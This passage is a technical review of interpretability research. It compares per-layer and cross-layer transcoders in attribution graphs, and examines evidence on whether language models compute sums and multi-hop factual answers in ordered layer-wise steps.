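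*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a 2025 post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, attributes this narrowness to the way sparsity rewards transcoders. Goodfire's researchers were also likely to find latents specialised for years near 11 because they selected latents from a graph for one prompt.

### When per-layer graphs count too many steps

Per-layer transcoders can cause the opposite error by adding steps to the graph. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that when each layer has its own dictionary, a persistent feature can be relearned in each one. If several layers amplify a feature, the graph shows a chain of latents even though the model has computed nothing new.

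We can calculate the effect for a simple case. Suppose the first of n layers reads the token and writes one unit of Copenhagen. Each later layer reads all the earlier copies equally and adds another unit, and the output reads every copy equally. With two layers, half of the output's input comes through a path of 2 edges and half through a path of 3, so the average is 2.5. For n layers, it is

2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

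With eight layers, attribution finds an average of 3.7 steps, the same as the per-layer figure for the capital-city analogy, even though these layers only repeat the city. A CLT that merged all eight latents would give 2 steps.

The formula also shows that a short average path doesn't rule out gradual refinement. If all 17 MLPs in the 18-layer model amplified the feature in this way, the average path length would be only 4.4, because many paths skip most of the intermediate copies.

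Layers that share a computation in parallel make the per-layer graph wider but not longer. If layers 8 and 9 both read Copenhagen and each writes part of Denmark, as in cross-layer superposition, the graph contains two Denmark latents side by side. Attribution overcounts steps when the upper layer also reads what the lower one wrote. This happens on the Copenhagen prompt, where each latent in the chain activates the next.

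Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism within a single layer that the layer doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that replaces every input entry with its absolute value. On random inputs, they learned the right solution, with separate latents for the positive and negative values of each entry. He then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that detected this whole input and produced the whole answer, although the layer processes it like any other. Training for sparsity favors this solution because it uses one latent instead of three.

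Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the memorised latent. The layer's Jacobian shows that the three entries are independent. The remaining latents were still slightly off, and Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

He also argues that a transcoder can't diverge far from the network, because it has to match the true result after every step. Two sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after each operation are probably the same program. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, which also has to reproduce every layer's write but can predict layer 17's write from a layer 1 latent that applies only one nonlinear function, whereas the network may have applied many in between.

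### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues checked their CLT graphs against the original model. For 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph from the model, one at a time, and compared the change in later latents with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so latents with a large influence in the graph usually had a large effect in the model. A latent's influence along all paths to the output also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activation did.

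These checks are less suited to finding skipped steps. A CLT latent writes to many layers, so the researchers fixed the MLP writes in a range of three layers at values computed without the latent, kept the attention patterns fixed, and ran the rest of the model normally. They note that this setup almost guarantees that the direct effects will match the graph, so the check is informative mainly about the indirect effects.

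The test would miss the error in the Boolean network. The fixed range would cover both layers, so removing a first-layer latent would change the intermediate values and the answer just as the CLT predicts. An experimenter would have to change only the intermediate values to expose the shortcut, and removing the CLT's latents one by one cannot do this if the CLT has no latent for that step.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test in which they changed the residual stream directly, for example in random directions or along the directions that latents read, and compared how the original model and the corrected replacement responded. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The sizes of the changes became especially inaccurate, and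 the researchers suspect this is because the replacement keeps the normalisation factors fixed.

The same test with per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosines. Their errors were smaller than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries they grew slightly faster over several layers. If skipped steps were a severe problem throughout the model, the CLT should have done clearly worse. But the test averages over many changes, so it could miss a shortcut that matters only for a particular phrase.

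Other comparisons mostly measure how well the dictionaries reproduce the model. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs for GPT-2 generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic. Adding a linear connection from input to output to each per-layer transcoder lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score, so a more accurate dictionary doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

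*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* compares the two dictionaries in an image model. Both stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only late MLPs, but did worse when they replaced all the MLPs for every token. The comparison is of the model's outputs, so it can't show which dictionary follows the model's steps more closely.

### What can a path length measure?

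Path lengths are most useful for comparing prompts with the same dictionary. Suppose one question requires an extra fact that a matched question doesn't, and its graph has longer paths. The dictionary's splitting and merging of features probably affects both graphs similarly, so the difference is some evidence of an extra step. But if a model uses both a two-step route and a direct shortcut, as Gemma 2 2B seems to do when it finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, the average path length falls between the two and can hide the extra step.

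For the capital-city analogy, the CLT's average of 2.3 edges and the per-layer transcoders' 3.7 can't be treated as lower and upper limits on the number of steps in the network, even though CLTs merge latents and per-layer transcoders repeat them. Both graphs leave out the steps by which attention chooses what to copy, and in both, the longest paths are the most often lost to error nodes. The averages also weight each path by the absolute value of its influence, so if one path adds 3 to the score for "Denmark" and another subtracts 3, both count fully although they cancel.

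On the Copenhagen prompt, intervening on the middle of the chain would be more informative than either chain length. An experimenter could erase the Denmark feature after it first appears and measure what later layers write. If they write less Copenhagen, the reinforcement in the per-layer graph is real, and the CLT graph leaves out part of the computation. If they write the same amount of Copenhagen and fully restore Denmark, the answer didn't depend on Denmark's first appearance.

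## Do recall, arithmetic and chained questions run as separate steps in order?

The number of latents on a path through an attribution graph depends on the dictionary, but there is reason to expect addition to take separate steps whatever dictionary is used. Ameisen and colleagues point out that no single latent can detect a sum if its only inputs are the two numbers, so the network has to compute something in between. For questions that chain several facts, experimenters can replace the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes.

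### Why a sum needs an intermediate step

When a model completes "1+4=", attention copies information about both numbers to the equals sign. If the attention pattern is fixed, the input to a latent at that position, before thresholding, contains one contribution from each number:

input(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + constant

It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent is active for 1+4 and for 2+3, both inputs on the left exceed its threshold. At least one input on the right must then exceed it too, so the latent is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6. A latent that detects "the sum is 5" and nothing else must therefore read some result that the network has already computed from both numbers. The same restriction applies to a neuron.

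In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues examined, lookup latents supply this result. Each one detects a particular combination, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. A later latent can take input from several lookup latents and detect that the sum ends in 5, whichever digits produced it. This is a step by the definition used here, because the later latent depends on a feature that neither number contains on its own.

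Cross-layer superposition can spread this step over several layers. With s = x + y, three neurons can together write a signal for "the sum is 5":

ReLU(s − 4) − 2·ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)

This equals 1 when s is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. All three neurons read only x and y, so they could be in one layer or in three neighbouring layers. A latent that detects the finished signal must come after all three. The computation therefore needs at least two stages in order, but we can't tell from this how many layers each stage takes.

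In a real model, the attention pattern also depends on the numbers, so attention can combine them in ways that a plain sum can't. Attention could do part of the intermediate step, and a graph with frozen attention patterns wouldn't show it.

### Parallel routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's production model, completes "calc: 36+59=". Information reaches the answer by three main routes. One uses only the final digits and finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The other two estimate the size of the sum from inputs such as "about 30" and "about 59", one with low precision and the other with moderate precision. An estimate in the nineties and a final digit of 5 together give 95.

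The researchers then set groups of latents to the negative of their normal activation in the original model. Suppressing the latents for either final digit weakened the lookup latents for 6+9 and the later latents for sums ending in 5 or 95, but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the latents for the approximate inputs weakened the size estimate but did not affect the final-digit route. The routes therefore run largely in parallel, and the steps within each run in order.

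Some of the wrong answers look as if the model computed the tens digit and the last digit separately. Suppressing the final digit 6 made the model output 98 with high confidence, which combines the original tens digit with the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing the 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such matches.

Almost no latent represented the complete answer until the very last layers. The researchers describe several heuristics that converge on the answer, which agrees with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who called arithmetic in language models a "bag of heuristics". The size estimate resembles the rough first guess in the gradual picture, but the model makes it exact by separately computing the final digit.

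These graphs come from a CLT, which can skip real steps (see the previous section). The restriction on sums limits this problem because it also applies to CLT latents, which can't detect a general sum directly from the inputs. The CLT could still replace a general rule in the network with many narrow lookup latents.

### Recalling a single fact

Early studies of factual recall also found ordered stages. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Geva, Bastings and colleagues reported in 2023 that MLPs at the subject's position progressively add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and attention in deeper layers then extracts the fact the question asks for. *Fact Finding*, by Nanda and colleagues (2023), located the lookup of a fact about a person in several early MLPs rather than in one.

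The graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has a similar structure. Their 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The words "plays" and "sport" activate latents that favour sports in general, while the name activates latents about basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower that for "football". Suppressing either the Michael Jordan latents or the "sport" latents strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group, so these two routes also run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball latents on the name's route also had a large effect, as expected if they are an intermediate step towards the answer.

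A more mixed set of latents identifies the person. One latent in layer 1 already detects the pair "Michael Jordan". Others respond to "Michael", to other celebrities, or to unrelated things as well as the name, and one of them responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers group all of these latents into one node because they play a similar role on this prompt, so the graph shows identification as a single step.

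When several layers share a step like this, it can look like gradual refinement. Suppose the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 each read the name and write 1 unit of "basketball", and a later attention sublayer passes on the fact if at least 3 units are present. A probe for basketball then reads 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 after successive layers. Removing any one of the five MLPs leaves 4 units, so the model still answers correctly, but removing three leaves 2 units and the model fails. Functionally, the model takes one step from the person to the sport and a second from the sport to the answer.

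More recent tests support the role of deep attention but suggest that MLPs play a larger part in the final stage. When Liu and colleagues corrupted attention outputs in deep layers at the last token of questions that combine several facts, the probability of the correct answer fell. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used the output matrix to decode what each sublayer wrote at the last token, and looked for writes that ranked the model's eventual prediction first. Across six models, at least one MLP write did so for 18–69% of correctly answered questions, and at least one attention write did so for 10–29%. MLPs seem to do more than attention to turn the fact into a prediction, though attention may deliver the fact.

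### Replacing Texas with California

A question that requires two facts gives a stronger test, because the experimenter knows what the intermediate result should be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely.

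Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the latents for "capital" weakened the capital-naming latents and left the Texas latents largely unchanged. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before they measured these effects.

They then replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California. They took the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas latents. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce this answer, so later layers must be able to read the state from the stream and use it to find the capital. Some substitutions of places that aren't US states also changed the answer, but they required a stronger intervention.

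The swap doesn't show that the model normally relies on Texas alone. Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 3 through Texas and 2 directly from Dallas. Replacing Texas with an equally strong California gives "Sacramento" 3 and leaves "Austin" with 2, so the answer changes even though two-fifths of the original score for "Austin" came directly from Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues find such a shortcut alongside the two-step route. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

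A similar swap works when the prompt never names the relation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses puzzles such as "Lausanne, Bern", where the model has to infer from examples that the answer is the capital of the city's country. When the researchers inserted a representation from a prompt about Oshawa, a Canadian city, into a prompt that ended with Florence, the model gave substantial probability to "Ottawa". The inserted representation apparently supplied the country, and the rest of the prompt still determined that the answer should be its capital.

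### When does the middle term appear?

Biran and colleagues looked for the same order in thousands of questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose answer is Yoko Ono. Researchers call each fact in the chain a hop and the unstated middle term, here John Lennon, the bridge entity. To exclude some guesses, Biran and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

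Patchscopes, the method used to locate the entities, copies a vector from one layer of the original run into another prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever the vector represents. If the description names John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding him. The table gives the average layer at which each event first occurred, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | Information moves to the last token | Answer readable at the last token | An MLP write ranks the prediction first |
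|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

The order is the same in all six models. After the answer becomes readable, many more layers pass (37 in the largest model) before an MLP write favours it in the output format. Both steps therefore seem to finish well before the last layer, which leaves many layers for strengthening the answer or converting its format.

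The averages are less precise than they look. Each covers only the questions for which the method found the event, and it found the bridge entity at the subject in only 46–75% of correct cases. Biran and colleagues also inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three descriptions each time, which gives each vector 96 chances of a match in a 32-layer model. The layers of the second run can supply facts themselves, so a vector that encodes only the song might lead to a description of John Lennon.

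*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same order without a second prompt. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the answer's probability began to rise at the position of the second relation.

If the second hop happens in higher layers than the first, a model may store both facts and still fail because the higher layers can't retrieve the second one. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a higher layer to the same position in a lower layer and running the model from there. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

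However, the researchers chose the best pair of layers after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation only shows the need for a control. The pattern of successes is better evidence than the total. In Llama 2 13B, copying at the last token worked best from high layers to low ones, as we would expect if the model needs another pass through layers that hold the fact.

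### Answers that appear before the chain is complete

Longer chains don't always follow this order. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They used only questions for which the model correctly answered both the whole question and each separate fact in it. The table gives the average layer at which an entity first became readable.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity, at the subject | GPT-J: answer, at the last token | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity, at the subject | Llama 3 8B: answer, at the last token |
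|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, Llama's answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which would be impossible if the model could only reach the answer by completing the chain. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common with more hops. GPT-J's averages don't show this trend, but they include only 42 four-hop questions.

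The researchers suggest that the wording of a question makes some answers likely before the model has worked through the chain. For example, a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so an early layer can favour the right one even if the model has not yet identified the person or place in between. An entity can therefore be readable in a layer even if the model did not look it up.

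To test whether these early guesses matter, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject in one run, then used the corrupted activations from that run to replace the originals. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last tokens lowered the probability of the answer more than corrupting the subject's position did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, the subject's position mattered much more. A chained question can therefore involve both an early guess at the answer and a sequence of lookups that later confirms or overrides it.

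### Small models that look up one fact per stage

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing all the facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on fictional people and relations, then asked questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The test questions combined the facts in ways that hadn't occurred in training.

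In a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions, probes could read all the intermediate people from the residual stream at the last token. To find out at which layers the model used each person, Yao and colleagues replaced that stream with the one from a question in which only that person in the chain was different. Replacing the first person had its largest effect in the first layer and little effect in later layers. Replacing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people mattered at successively higher layers.

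Once the model has looked up the second person, it no longer depends on the first, so changing the first does not harm its answer. This is the clearest evidence of ordered steps among these studies, because we would not expect a model that kept refining one estimate of the answer to stop depending on each person in turn.

The model needed a lot of training to learn this order. In the larger of two fictional worlds, it needed 100 times as many training questions for four-hop questions as for two-hop ones. When the researchers introduced two-hop and three-hop questions first, it needed only five times as many as for two-hop questions. The model then learned the first lookup in low layers and added later lookups in higher layers.

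Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers to follow k hops, where p is the number of bits per number, d the width of the stream and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, and can't explain why the trained model spread four hops over several layers.

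The interventions suggest that this model looked up one person after another, although a chain can in principle take fewer stages than it has hops. A model could combine "instructor of the teacher of" into a single relation before applying it to Jennifer. With four relations, it could combine two pairs in parallel, combine the results, and then apply the outcome to the person, which takes three stages instead of four. Sixteen relations would take five stages. This would require more storage, since 20 relations form 400 ordered pairs and 160,000 sequences of four.

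### Do more hops use higher layers?

Csordás and colleagues looked for such an order in large pretrained models and didn't find one. They used MQuAKE and MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, with 20 random examples for each number of hops or level of difficulty. If longer chains need later layers, the average depth of the important layers should increase. They measured it with

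depth score = [1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + … + L·e(L)] / [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L)]

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens. The score showed no sign of rising with the number of hops or the difficulty of the problem.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an uninformative average to find the last layer at which the model still needed information from that token. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. In a two-hop example the results were less clear, but the second half of the network again showed no sign of useful computation. They conclude that these models use a fixed amount of computation for every problem rather than building a longer sequence of intermediate results for harder ones.

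The depth score is not very sensitive to a single extra step. If each of 80 layers has an importance of 1, the score is 40.5. If an extra step doubles the importance of layer 60, the score rises only to 40.7, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples. If the step doubles the importance of layer 35 instead, the score falls slightly, to 40.4, even though the model has done more computation. The score also measures only effects on later tokens, so it misses a final lookup at the answer position that affects only the next word.

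The researchers also did not report that the models answered the sampled questions correctly. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got both the final answer and all the required facts right for about a third of the four-hop questions. Llama 3.1 70B should do better, but there is no reason to expect a model to use more layers for a chain it can't complete.

Arithmetic with several numbers also doesn't have to run in order. Attention can combine all the terms of a sum at once, so later terms don't have to stay important into higher layers than earlier terms do. A problem in which each operation depends on the previous result would be a better test of whether the steps run in order.

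Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Csordás and colleagues trained two kinds of 244-million-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. One was a standard transformer, and the other was MoEUT, which reuses the same layers. In the four examples they examined, later steps of the calculation used more depth in every model. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when training didn't require it to predict the text of the question. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly failed to produce the effect.

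This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only four examples, but it agrees with the clearer result from Yao and colleagues. Standard transformers can learn to run earlier steps in earlier layers if their training rewards it. Training on ordinary text may reward this less, because the text often states the intermediate results or repeats the answer often enough for the model to memorise it.

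### Fixed layers and memorised answers

A model can use the same depth for every question and still run steps in order if each step usually happens at particular layers. In Biran and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31, both in the lower half of the 80-layer network. A one-hop question could use the same layers for its only lookup, with the remaining layers relaying the result. This would also explain why Csordás and colleagues found so little dependence between layers in the second half, even though the lower half contains real steps. But a model that can do lookups at only two places in its depth can't follow four hops in order. It would have to guess, combine some relations in advance or use a memorized answer.

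Memorised answers are common enough that researchers now design tests to exclude them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near that phrase, without finding the year. They therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

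Some models can answer chained questions that they are unlikely to have memorised. Redwood Research published a test with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" (86, so radon). Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These scores show that the models can combine the facts internally, but they don't show which layers are involved or whether the steps follow the order of the question.

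*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives limited evidence about the layers. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was ordinary knowledge. These successes can't be memorised answers, because the invented fact was new.

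The failures could have the cause that Biran and colleagues proposed, which is that the higher layers can't retrieve the second fact. Pretraining presents ordinary facts in many contexts and may store them at several depths, while fine-tuning may store an invented fact at only one. One could test this by locating the layers that store each invented fact and checking whether the model succeeds when the second fact is stored in higher layers than the first.
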